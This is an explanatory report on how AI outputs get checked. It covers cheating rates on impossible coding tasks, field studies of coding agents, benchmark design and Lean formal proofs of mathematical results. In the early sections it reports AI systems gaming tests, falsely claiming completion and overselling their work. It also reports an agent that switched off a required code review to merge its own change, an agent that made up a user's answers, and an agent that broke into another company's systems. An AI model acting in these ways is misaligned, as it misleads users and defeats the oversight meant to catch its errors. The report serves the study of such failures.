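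Anthropic ran such a test for the system card of Claude Opus 4.7, the document that describes the model's abilities and risks. It ran the test again with an instruction not to cheat. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card* reproduces the results:

| Model | Tried to cheat by default | Tried to cheat when told not to |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.0% | 25.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45.0% | 37.5% |
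| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40.0% | 27.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45.0% | 12.5% |

Every figure is a multiple of 2.5%, which is consistent with 40 attempts per model. If that is right, each default rate has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points, so the differences in that column are weak evidence that the models really differ. But Opus 4.7's fall from 45% to 12.5% is unlikely to be due to chance.

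A single instruction can prevent most of the cheating, but it does not always work. *Reward Hacking* gives Anthropic's results for impossible tasks that involve operating a computer through its graphical interface. The instruction reduced Mythos Preview's cheating rate from 13.3% to 3.8%, but Opus 4.6 cheated more often with it (31.6%) than without (24.0%).

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a different impossible programming task. The model falsely reported completing it in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.5* system card. GPT-5.5 showed no deception on Apollo's other tests for concealed actions.

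Apollo's 29% and Anthropic's 45% are not comparable, because Apollo counted false reports and Anthropic counted attempts to cheat the tests. This difference matters for oversight because running the tests exposes a false report but not a successful cheat, which makes the tests pass.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that such behaviour seems to get worse as tasks get harder, and that impossible tasks are the extreme case. Misbehaviour is much rarer in everyday work, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* reports that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. On real coding tasks from OpenAI's staff, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to only about once in 400 tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Examples included making up research results and uploading sensitive data to unapproved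 services.

The next generation did much better on one related test. OpenAI built the test after one of its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. It measures how often a model exceeds its authorised scope when facing a difficult or impossible task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its products. The test involves hacking rather than ordinary programming, so it does not show how often GPT-6 Astra would falsely claim to have finished a program.

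noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports another encouraging result. The model never tried to get around a refusal by OpenAI's automatic reviewer, even when the reviewer was easy to evade and the task was otherwise impossible. However, its written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's when testers asked it to evade monitoring. OpenAI also added a caution to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) a few days after publication: a lack of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

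### Work that a program cannot easily check

Impossible tasks are artificial, but the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes similar problems from real work in *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026). He writes that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 often oversold their work, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. This happened mostly in tasks that were large or difficult, were not ordinary software engineering, or had results that a program could not easily check.

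Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to reproduce a published experiment on language models and try some variations. It often skipped substantial parts without mentioning it. Models typically skipped the harder parts, where they were more likely to fail and a program could not easily check the result. Yet when Greenblatt asked whether they had followed the full instructions, they typically answered at once that they had not.

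Using a second AI system as a reviewer helped in simple cases. In harder ones, the first system's write-up sometimes convinced the reviewer that the work was done, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. Runs in which the first system cheated could also get better reviews than runs without cheating that had achieved more.

Greenblatt thought the likely cause was that training on hard-to-grade tasks rewards work that looks good, not that the models were deliberately sabotaging the work. Greenblatt gave a 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year, but thought similar ones would very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and automatic checks don't help.

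This is one experienced user's impression, and Greenblatt notes that running models for long periods on very hard tasks probably makes the problems more common. The two explanations are also hard to separate, because the work that was hard to check was often hard to do as well.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, followed up by measuring how often such behaviour occurs. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* analyses 8,600 records of people working with AI coding agents, some from Transluce's own work and the rest from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of sessions with open-source developers. The researchers looked for *overselling*, which means giving the user a better impression of the work than the evidence supports, and *monitor evasion*, which means weakening a check on the work without permission.

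Claude Opus 5, an AI model, judged each session against detailed criteria. A case counted as severe only if it was blatant or had serious consequences. The researchers developed the criteria with the help of another model, tried them on 100 random sessions, and compared some of the verdicts with their own. They also had a third model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argue that the agent had done nothing wrong in every case that Claude rated severe, and they revised the criteria where the models disagreed.

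Severe monitor evasion occurred in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and severe overselling in 1.8%. Overselling of any severity occurred in 34.7% of the SWE-chat sessions and 5.7% of Transluce's own sessions.

In one severe case, a project required an approving review before anyone could merge a change. The agent told the user that the automatic checks had passed, switched off the review requirement, merged its own change and switched the requirement back on. The project's systems then deployed the change automatically. In another session, a broken tool returned sixteen blank answers to questions meant for the user. The agent made up the answers and saved them as the user's decisions.

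The rates could be misleadingly high or low. Almost half of the severe monitor evasion came from one user, perhaps because that user's projects had unusually explicit review rules. Many other sessions had no review to evade, so the rate is probably higher among sessions that did. The researchers also tried hard to avoid false accusations in severe cases, and they had difficulty detecting what an agent had failed to do or mention.

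The analysis confirms that real coding agents oversell their work and weaken checks. It does not test Greenblatt's more specific observation, because it does not compare work that a program can check easily with work that is harder to check automatically.

The distinction between machine-checkable and human-interpreted outputs might matter for research code. Bowkis and colleagues note that even tasks that look crisp contain many judgement calls. Suppose an AI writes a script to compare two training methods, and the tests check that the script reads the data and produces scores between 0 and 1. The script will still pass if it counts blank answers as correct. If this mistake favours the method the researchers hoped would win, they may have little reason to look for it.

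### How much better tests help

Better tests can catch many of these mistakes. In *property-based testing*, a programmer states something that should be true for all inputs, and a tool generates many inputs to look for a counterexample. For the leap-year function, one such property is that any 400 consecutive years contain exactly 97 leap years. The faulty function gives 100, so any 400-year span the tool tries will expose the mistake.

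As with the sorting specification, someone still has to choose good properties. A function that labeled the first 97 years of every 400 as leap years would satisfy this property but be wrong about most leap years.

Hidden tests prevent a model from fitting its code to the expected answers or editing the tests, but human reviewers can still reject code that passes them. The fixes that the maintainers in METR's study rejected had passed hidden tests.

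*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan et al., 2026) describes a more thorough benchmark from the AI company Cognition. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped create its 150 tasks, spending more than 40 hours on each. Each task's author tried to get a deliberately bad solution past the checks, then wrote an unusual but correct solution to make sure the checks would accept it. If a model writes its own tests, the benchmark runs them on the original faulty code, where they should fail. Other checks limit which files a change may touch.

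Cognition reports that its coding benchmark, FrontierCode, has a false-positive rate 81% lower than that of another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. If SWE-Bench Pro wrongly accepted ten solutions, FrontierCode would wrongly accept about two. Cognition is assessing its own product, and elsewhere in the announcement the 81% seems to cover wrongly rejected solutions too. Still, the figure suggests that weak tests cause much of the problem. FrontierCode's stricter standard was also much harder to meet. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks.

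Stricter tests can reject good code. OpenAI notes that programmers often write tests for one particular change, so the tests may fail a different solution that works equally well. METR found little sign of this in SWE-bench Verified. Maintainers reviewed AI-written fixes that had failed the tests and found valid fixes for only 1 of 27 problems, though the sample was not random.

However good the tests were, they would miss some reasons for rejecting code. In one FrontierCode task, the model has to write a new function that prints all of a program's warnings. For warnings of several lines, Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly. Users see the same text either way, so no test of the output could distinguish this code from the version the maintainer wanted, and a formal proof about the output would hold for both. The maintainer objected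 because if someone later changes where the function sends its warnings, the remaining lines will still go to the old place.

For requirements like this, FrontierCode has a language model compare the code with the maintainers' written instructions. This automates the verdict, but the verdict still depends on one project's idea of good code. Even people who know a project well can disagree about that. The maintainers in METR's study rejected about a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had already accepted.

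## AI proofs of Erdős problems and whether they prove what was meant

Mathematicians, by contrast, seldom disagree for long about whether a proof is correct. Proofs are therefore the AI outputs best suited to automatic checking, and in 2026 machines checked several that were millions of lines long. As with the sorting program, though, someone still has to check that the formal statement matches what people meant.

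### How Lean checks a proof

Lean, used in the sorting example, is a *proof assistant*, software that checks every step of the proofs people or AI systems write in it. It is the most popular proof assistant among mathematicians, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026). Any new proof can use the nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions in Lean's shared library, Mathlib.

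A simple example is the proof that the sum of two even numbers is even, where "even" means "twice some whole number". If *a* = 2*j* and *b* = 2*k*, then *a* + *b* = 2(*j* + *k*), which is also twice a whole number. The author usually writes this proof as a short script, which Lean expands into a complete record of the steps, including the rule of arithmetic that turns 2*j* + 2*k* into 2(*j* + *k*). A small core of Lean called the *kernel* then accepts or rejects the proof. Regardless of who wrote the script, the kernel checks that each step follows from the axioms, the rules of logic or theorems it has already accepted, and that the steps together prove the stated theorem.

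Now suppose the author mistakenly defines "even" as "four times some whole number". The same proof works with 4 in place of 2, and the kernel accepts it. The theorem is true, but it is not about even numbers. This is a *misformalisation*, a formal statement that differs in meaning from the informal one its author intended.

Some misformalisations reveal themselves. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a Lean version that looks right:

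*For all natural numbers* a, b, c *and* n, *if* n ≥ 3 *then* aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.

In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as well formed, but nobody can prove it, and anyone who tried would soon find out why. The mistake about even numbers is more dangerous because the wrong statement can still be proved.

### What Comparator requires

Someone who receives a long AI-written proof needs to know that it proves their statement and not one that merely resembles it. The organisation that develops Lean maintains a free tool for this, called Comparator. The user supplies a *challenge* file, which contains the statement they trust but no proof, and the AI system supplies a *solution* file. As Lean's *Comparator* documentation explains, the tool builds each file in a sandbox, so that code in the solution cannot interfere with the verdict, and accepts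 the solution only if it meets four conditions:

1. The theorem in the solution has exactly the same statement as the one in the challenge.
2. Every definition that the statement depends on is identical too. A solution cannot quietly change what "even" means.
3. The proof uses only permitted axioms, normally Lean's three standard ones. Lean accepts an axiom without proof, so a solution that added the conjecture as an axiom would prove nothing. This condition also catches `sorry`, the word that marks a missing step, because Lean treats it as an axiom.
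4. The kernel rechecks the entire solution from the beginning, whatever the AI system's own copy of Lean reported.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom use Comparator to mark a benchmark of open mathematical problems for Epoch AI. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom runs a website that collects them. Bloom picked 68 conjectures from the 652 problems still open, looking for the hardest and most interesting. An AI system has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% of them, and the other four systems resolved none.

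This check requires trusting the kernel, Comparator, its sandbox and the computer they run on. It also requires trusting the challenge statement, which Comparator cannot check. Fifty of the statements came from Formal Conjectures, Google DeepMind's library of open problems in Lean. An AI pipeline wrote the other 18, and Bloom read each one to confirm that it faithfully represented the original problem.

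Questions that ask for a value rather than a yes or no need more care. The Hadwiger–Nelson problem asks how many colours it takes to colour every point of a plane so that no two points at distance 1 have the same colour. The answer is 5, 6 or 7. If a challenge left a blank for the number, a solver could fill it with "the smallest number of colours that works" and prove that this equals itself. Comparator would accept that, so its documentation says another verifier, possibly a person, must always check such answers. Adamczewski and Bloom avoided this by asking three yes-or-no questions, one for each candidate.

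### Google DeepMind's 700 problems

An earlier study shows how much can go wrong without a fixed formal statement. For *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran an AI research agent called Aletheia in December 2025 on the 700 problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. Aletheia wrote its proofs in ordinary mathematical language, not in Lean, and its own AI verifier also worked in ordinary language. The verifier narrowed the responses to 212 that might be correct, and mathematicians then examined those.

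Of the 212 responses, 12 were too ambiguous to mark, for example because the question was open-ended. Of the other 200, 137 were fundamentally wrong and 63 were technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 answered the question Erdős meant to ask.

The other 50 proofs were valid, but they didn't prove what was meant. Most often, Aletheia had misread a technical term with more than one accepted meaning, because nobody had given it the website's conventions. In other cases, the website had miscopied the problem or Erdős had misstated it. Aletheia's solution to problem 75, for instance, was correct and not trivial, and the website's wording matched Erdős's paper, but outside experts then pointed out that the paper's wording was flawed. Many, but not all, of the misread problems had trivial solutions, so an easy proof is only a partial warning sign.

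If Aletheia had written its proofs in Lean, the kernel would have rejected the 137 wrong ones. It would have accepted the 50 misdirected ones, provided the Lean statements contained the same misreadings. Giving Aletheia a reviewed Lean statement of each problem in advance would have prevented many of the 50, because a Lean definition has only one meaning. But the reviewer would have had to notice errors in Erdős's own wording, which took outside experts for problem 75. Lean might also have excluded some good answers, since few of the research results that a proof might cite exist in Lean.

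Feng and colleagues spent the most effort checking whether the solutions answered the intended problems and whether anyone had already published them. Eight of the 13 were already in the literature, although Aletheia had apparently rediscovered three of these on its own. The team judged that none of the remaining five was worth a research paper by itself.

AI systems have become far better at mathematics since then, so a repeat of the study would probably find a much smaller share of wrong proofs. It might also find fewer misreadings, but a stronger system could prove more of its misread versions of the problems.

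### Erdős problem 124

The same thing happened with a proof that Lean had checked. At the end of November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle solved Erdős problem 124 and proved its solution in Lean without human help.

The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of a given set of bases, such as 3, 4 and 7, with each power of each base used at most once. The fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each base *d*, must add up to at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add up to exactly 1.

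In the version Aristotle solved, 1 counts as a power of every base, so the available numbers are

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

For example, 15 = 9 + 4 + 1 + 1. A short argument shows that every whole number works. For any number *x* on the list, the powers of *d* smaller than *x* add up to at least (*x* − 1)/(*d* − 1). By the condition on the fractions, adding this up over all the bases gives at least *x* − 1. So each number on the list is at most one more than the sum of the numbers before it. If sums of the earlier numbers include every total from 0 up to their full sum, adding *x* to the available numbers extends that range without leaving a gap. Repeating this step reaches every whole number.

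The harder version leaves out the 1s and, in its general form, any fixed number of the next powers too. It also requires that the bases have no common factor because, for example, sums of even numbers are never odd. With bases 3, 4 and 7, the list starts at 3, and the sum of the numbers before a given entry may be 3 smaller than it was with the 1s included. This can leave gaps between the numbers that the list can produce as sums, so the short argument fails.

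Bloom explained the difference in *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), a discussion among Lean users. The harder version comes from a 1996 paper that Erdős wrote with three colleagues. The easier one appears in two fairly obscure problem lists from 1997 that Erdős wrote alone. Bloom speculated that Erdős may have meant the harder version there too and left something out by mistake, but nobody knows.

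Aristotle's proof is correct and answers a question that Erdős did ask, but it does not address the harder question, which was probably the one of interest. Before Bloom commented, Buzzard had warned in the same discussion that someone who knew the problems should first confirm the statement, "before everyone goes crazy".

An AI system proved one reading of part of problem 741 and disproved another. The problem refers to the *density* of a set of whole numbers, which is roughly the share of all whole numbers that belong to it. For some sets this share does not approach a fixed value as the numbers get larger, so mathematicians also use an upper density and a lower density. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, the system disproved the conjecture for exact density and proved it for upper density, while the version for lower density was still open. Lean had checked both results, but whether they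 solved the problem depended on what Erdős meant by "density".

### How often formal statements are wrong

The Formal Conjectures project gives some idea of how common misformalisation is. It contained 3,604 statements on 2 October 2026, and its maintainers had by then accepted 511 fixes for misformalisations, according to *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues, 2026).

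Browning and colleagues, including Buzzard, spent ten months writing 50 Lean statements by hand. Each is the main result of a recent paper in the *Annals of Mathematics*, a top mathematics journal, and they started with the results that were easiest to state in Lean. They reviewed every statement in depth, then asked two AI models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to look for errors. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50.

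In seven others, the Lean statement matched the paper but the published theorem was false as written, usually because it left out a trivial assumption. One theorem bounds a positive quantity above by some multiple of the logarithm of another number. If that number is 1, its logarithm is 0, and the bound fails because a positive quantity can't be at most 0. An expert reader would assume the number is at least 2, but the Lean statement has to include that assumption.

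AI systems can also write the statements. In *Paper2Lean*, Bai, Li and colleagues (2026) used one to translate 20 papers on mathematical optimisation into Lean, complete with proofs. All 20 translations passed Lean's checks and had no missing steps. Four experts then compared 494 definitions, lemmas and theorems with the papers and judged that 21 did not match. (The paper's results for each translation add up to 24 of 497.) If the system repeatedly failed to prove a statement, it could add assumptions to that statement. Sometimes this restored an assumption the paper had left implicit, but in one case the system assumed the key facts it was supposed to derive.

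These figures are about 14%, 22% and 4%, but they do not show that AI systems write more accurate statements than people do. The figure for Formal Conjectures counts corrections, so a statement corrected twice counts twice and an unnoticed error doesn't count. The 22% covers only what the AI audit found after a careful human review, so it leaves out mistakes the reviewers had already caught. The 4% includes definitions and minor lemmas, many of them presumably simpler than the main theorem of an *Annals* paper. It also relies on human reviewers alone, and if they missed as much as the *Annals* team did, the true figure is higher.

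### AI auditors

The *Annals* audit is good evidence that AI systems can find errors that experts overlook in formal statements. Its instructions also encouraged the models to look for a surprisingly simple proof or disproof of each theorem. This was a clever request because the kernel can check the result, so nobody has to trust the auditor's judgement. If Lean accepts a disproof of a theorem that mathematicians accept, something is wrong with either the Lean statement or the published one.

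An auditor that reports no problems offers nothing similar. *What Has Actually Been Proved* (Venturim, Silva and colleagues, 2026) measured how reliable such reports are. Its tool, LeanTrail, looks for each of a paper's theorems, lemmas and definitions in a Lean project. A language model judges whether the statements match. A conventional program checks whether the proof is complete, so the model cannot mistake an unfinished proof for a finished one.

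One mismatch in their test material came from the order of two phrases. The paper's theorem requires a single constant *c* that works for every set of numbers, but the Lean version lets *c* depend on the set. This is a much weaker claim, just as "every door has a key that opens it" is weaker than "one key opens every door".

Two human annotators had agreed on the right answers for 98 items from three projects. LeanTrail matched 91.8% of these answers with Gemini 3.8 Flash as the judge and 92.5% with GPT-6 Sol, but the two models made different kinds of mistake. Of the items Gemini labelled fully formalised, 17.9% were not. GPT-6 Sol never applied that label wrongly, but it recognised only 52.4% of the fully formalised items because it counted differences against them that the annotators thought immaterial. Only seven of the 98 items were fully formalised, so the percentages for this category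 are rough.

GPT-6 Sol's errors are better for oversight because they give a person some extra reading but do not let a weakened theorem through. Repeating the audit would not help much, because each model gave nearly identical answers in all three runs. Venturim and colleagues recommend that a person confirm any reported match before relying on it.

### How much reading the check saves

Checking a statement usually takes far less reading than checking a proof. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published solutions to ten problems with no progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, an internal model found the arguments, people used the same model to prepare the manuscripts, and the model then proved each result in Lean.

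The manuscripts total 249 pages. OpenAI also published a file that lists twelve main results, with the name and location of each Lean theorem and the axioms it uses. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) points out that a reader who wants to check the translation has to read twelve statements. The file marks these statements "agent-reviewed", which presumably means that AI agents, but not people, had compared them with the manuscripts.

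Checking twelve statements can still be a lot of work, because a reader also has to check any definitions they use that are not in Mathlib. Xena gives two extreme examples. A Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, relies on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom has proved in Lean the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The crucial definitions for the statement of that theorem take up about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the important ones carefully.

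Buzzard's best evidence that the classification is stated correctly is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for that theorem because if the code had defined one of the groups wrongly, the true group would probably be missing from the list, making the statement false and unprovable. The argument is much weaker for a theorem like problem 124, where a small change made the statement easier to prove but left it true.

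A Lean file may also prove less than the paper it accompanies. In October OpenAI released 722 more mathematics papers. Buzzard counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code, and for about 38 of them the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which dates from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but someone who knew only that the paper had checked Lean code could easily assume it did.

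### What human reviewers added

Mathematicians also reviewed the ten August results by reading the proofs. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) examined 18 assessments of the individual chapters and found no confirmed substantive error in any main result. The assessments vary in depth, and in several the reviewers accepted parts of the argument without rederiving them.

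The most serious reservation was about the proof of Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives the largest possible volume of certain convex shapes. One reviewer wanted a major revision because some steps were too compressed to check independently. The main result also has a complete Lean proof, so the reviewer's objection casts more doubt on the written explanation than on the theorem.

Another objection was mistaken. An early audit appeared to find that a formula in the chapter on quantum games used the probability of success where it needed the probability of failure. The manuscript marked failure with a bar above a letter, but the software that extracted the text from the PDF had dropped the bar. The auditors withdrew the objection after checking the original page. This kind of error cannot affect the kernel's check, which does not use the PDF.

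Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish the theorem in Lean, the theorem in the manuscript and the achievement that OpenAI advertised. Lean checks only the first. For example, their reviewers judged the new bounds for computing a matrix's permanent very likely correct, but wanted the manuscript to say more clearly that some of its methods were already well known.

Human review at this level takes a lot of work. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid and Srivastava, 2026) tested AI systems on ten research problems and had experts referee the answers, which were in ordinary mathematical language. According to Adamczewski and Bloom, thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three reading each one. The referees could judge originality and clarity and ask for revisions, none of which Comparator can do. But the organisers would have to repeat all that work for every new AI system.

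### The large proofs of autumn 2026

Nobody could have refereed some of the proofs that followed. Older formal proofs took years of human labour. The one for the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. On 4 September Anthropic announced a 13-million-line Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which its AI had produced in 11 days, based on the known proof. Buzzard's computer ran out of memory while checking it, so Anthropic gave him access to a machine with 96 processor cores.

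Four days later OpenAI announced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. It shows that a fluid initially at rest can develop a singularity in finite time under a smooth force. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* asked whether a result that depends on a force meets the terms of the million-dollar Millennium Prize. People can only answer that by reading the prize's official description, which lists four statements, A to D. Proving any one of them would settle the problem, and the last two allow a force. OpenAI says it proved those two, though it does not intend to claim the prize. The proof does not settle what happens to a fluid without a force.

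On 20 November the number theorist Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, without a single comment. To know what it proves, people had to read only the statement and the definitions behind it. In words, Mathlib's version of the hypothesis is:

If ζ(*s*) = 0, and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and *s* ≠ 1, then the real part of *s* is 1/2.

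Here ζ is the Riemann zeta function, which encodes how the primes are distributed, and *s* is a complex number. ζ is known to be zero at the negative even numbers, and the hypothesis concerns all its other zeros. The zeta function has no value at 1, but a function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns a value there and the condition *s* ≠ 1 excludes that point.

Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted this statement long before the proof existed, so checking it was much easier than checking a new one. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that volunteers reread the definitions by hand after the announcement. They also wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib. Two independent tools, one of them Comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the statement in that file.

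Dozens of people built the code and obtained the same exported proof. Breitner's *Riemann con leche* (2026) explains that Lean's developers recommend running several independent checkers in case one has a bug, and that every checker that finished accepted the proof. The day after the announcement, the Lean and Mathlib communities published a joint statement, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certifying that both the theorem's statement and its proof were correct.

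Alpöge also proved a generalised version of the hypothesis. Maier notes that this version covers one family of functions, the Dirichlet L-functions, while mathematicians often use the name "Generalized Riemann Hypothesis" for a claim about broader families. A reader who knew only the name might think the proof covers more than it does.

When Maier wrote, nobody could explain the whole proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Even Alpöge said that he still did not understand large parts of it. He and Claude wrote a draft in ordinary mathematical language that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he decided not to publish it. He expects that mathematicians will be able to simplify the argument enormously.

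## A verified compression program and a false proof

Lean can check proofs about programs as well as proofs about numbers, but most AI-written software comes without a proof. In early 2026, for example, Anthropic used a team of AI agents to write a C compiler. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code in two weeks for under $20,000, and the compiler could build a working version of Linux. Leonardo de Moura (2026) pointed out in *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* that nobody was formally verifying the compiler.

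Lean-zip, a project from about the same time, did come with a proof. Ten AI agents used Lean, which De Moura created, to rewrite zlib, a widely used C library for compressing data. Their version passed the test suite, and they proved several theorems about it without human help.

### What the lean-zip theorem covers

One of the main theorems appears in de Moura's slides. In words, it is:

*For any data smaller than one gigabyte, and at any compression level, compressing the data and then decompressing the result gives back exactly the original.*

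A later version, in Lean's June 2026 slides, replaces the gigabyte with a user-set limit on output size. There are more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ different files of exactly 1,000 bytes, so no amount of testing could establish either version.

However, the theorem only covers the two functions working together. If both returned their input unchanged, they would satisfy it without compressing anything, much as a program that returns a list unchanged satisfies half of the sorting specification. The theorem also doesn't require that other programs can read the compressed files, though a test suite can check this. Nor does it cover how the decompressor handles data that lean-zip's own compressor didn't produce, such as a damaged download or a file built by an attacker.

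Senjak (2018) had already proved a similar theorem in a doctoral thesis. Senjak wrote a compressor for Deflate, the format zlib uses, and used the proof assistant Coq (now called Rocq) to prove that decompression reverses it. Senjak believed this was the first such proof. lean-zip was new because AI agents did the work.

### 106 million test runs

In April 2026 the programming-languages researcher Kiran Gopinathan tested lean-zip by *fuzzing*, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs and watching for crashes and memory errors. Gopinathan writes in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on the blog To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!, that a Claude agent did most of the work. Gopinathan first removed the theorems and documentation, in case the agent gave up early when it learned that the code was verified.

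The agent ran 16 fuzzers in parallel for about 19 hours. They covered six parts of the library that an attacker might target, including decompression and archive reading. The agent also wrote 48 test files by hand, based on known weaknesses in zlib. Altogether, the program ran 105,823,818 times.

The verified code had no memory errors. The agent, which did not know about the proofs, called lean-zip one of the most memory-safe pieces of software it had analysed. It credited Lean's type system, which rules out whole classes of mistakes that C programmers make. So the result is probably evidence for the language at least as much as for the theorem, and a program written in Lean without proofs might also have done well.

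The agent did find two faults elsewhere. One was in Lean's *runtime*, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program uses for jobs such as reserving memory. When a program requested an enormous block of memory, an addition in the runtime could overflow and produce a small number. The runtime then reserved far too little space, and incoming data could overwrite other memory. Every version of Lean 4 at the time had this fault, and a fix was awaiting approval when Gopinathan wrote about it.

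The second fault was in lean-zip's ZIP archive parser, which read the size of a file's contents from the header and used it without checking it. A 156-byte file could have a header giving a size of several exabytes, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the size in the header with the actual size of the file.

The agents had proved nothing about the parser, so the crash did not contradict any theorem. The runtime fault is more serious because the runtime is part of the trusted base. A proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime runs the program correctly, and someone reading the theorem would have no reason to look at a C++ memory-allocation function.

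In lean-zip, though, the same missing check exposed both faults. An attacker could trigger the runtime fault with a ZIP file that claimed an even larger size. If the parser had refused any size larger than the file itself, neither attack would have worked. One could prove that the parser does this, but someone has to think of asking for the proof. Lean's logic puts no limit on memory, so a proof that the parser returns the right contents would not by itself rule out a crash.

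### CompCert, seL4 and the cost of proof

CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed in the 2000s, is a well-known earlier example of verified software. They proved in Coq that the assembly code it produces behaves as the C source code allows. The proof depends on correct descriptions of both languages, on Coq, and on the tools that turned the verified compiler into a running program. The work took a few person-years.

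Researchers who tested CompCert in 2011 found no bugs in its verified optimisation passes but some in its unverified front end. Gopinathan saw the same pattern in lean-zip.

seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, which has nothing to do with the kernel of a proof assistant. In 2009 its developers proved, in the proof assistant Isabelle, that about 8,700 lines of C code matched a precise description of what the kernel should do. They assumed that the C compiler, the hardware, the start-up code and some hand-written assembly code were correct. Later work removed the need to trust the compiler. The original proof took about 20 person-years, a little under half of which went into general methods and tools.

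AI has made such work much faster. According to de Moura, Ilya Sergey used Claude to verify the part of the programming language Move that controls how programs share data. Sergey's team produced 39,000 lines of Lean in 27 working days and estimated that the work would have taken five to six months without AI, which makes it perhaps four or five times faster. Claude handled the routine cases and repaired broken proofs, but people had to devise the new proof strategies. Models have become much better at proofs since then.

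Proofs also need maintenance. Engineers at Amazon Web Services are building a verified compiler, similar to CompCert, for the company's AI chips. The project has about 200,000 lines of Lean. The specification of the chips' instructions changes several times a week, and each change may require updating the proofs. A complete proof that compilation preserves a program's meaning is still a long-term goal.

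Proving something about a simplified model of a program can be sensible when tests compare the model with the real program. AWS does this for Cedar, a language for rules about who may access what. Its engineers prove theorems about a Lean model roughly a tenth the size of the production code. Every night they run about 100 million random tests to check that the model and the production code give the same answers, and they don't release a new version unless the proofs and tests are up to date. The tests cannot guarantee that the two always agree, but they directly check an assumption that the proofs rely on.

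### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

lean-zip's faults were outside the proof, and the checker had done its job. Three months later, Lean's kernel accepted a proof of something that had not been proved at all.

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even, and multiplying it by 3 and adding 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1.

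On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the conjecture, written with AI assistance and with no missing steps. It relied on a *soundness bug*, an error that lets a checker accept an invalid proof. Kumar published it to make a point about proof checkers and did not claim to have solved the problem. The disproof accompanied the launch of a company that uses Candle, a formally verified proof checker that Kumar helped write.

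Three days later Gopinathan cut the disproof down to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. A contradiction is the worst thing a proof checker can accept, because any statement can be proved from it. If the checker has accepted both "A" and "not A", then "A or B" follows from "A", whatever B is. Since "not A" rules out A, B follows. B could be the Collatz conjecture, its negation or a claim that a faulty program is safe.

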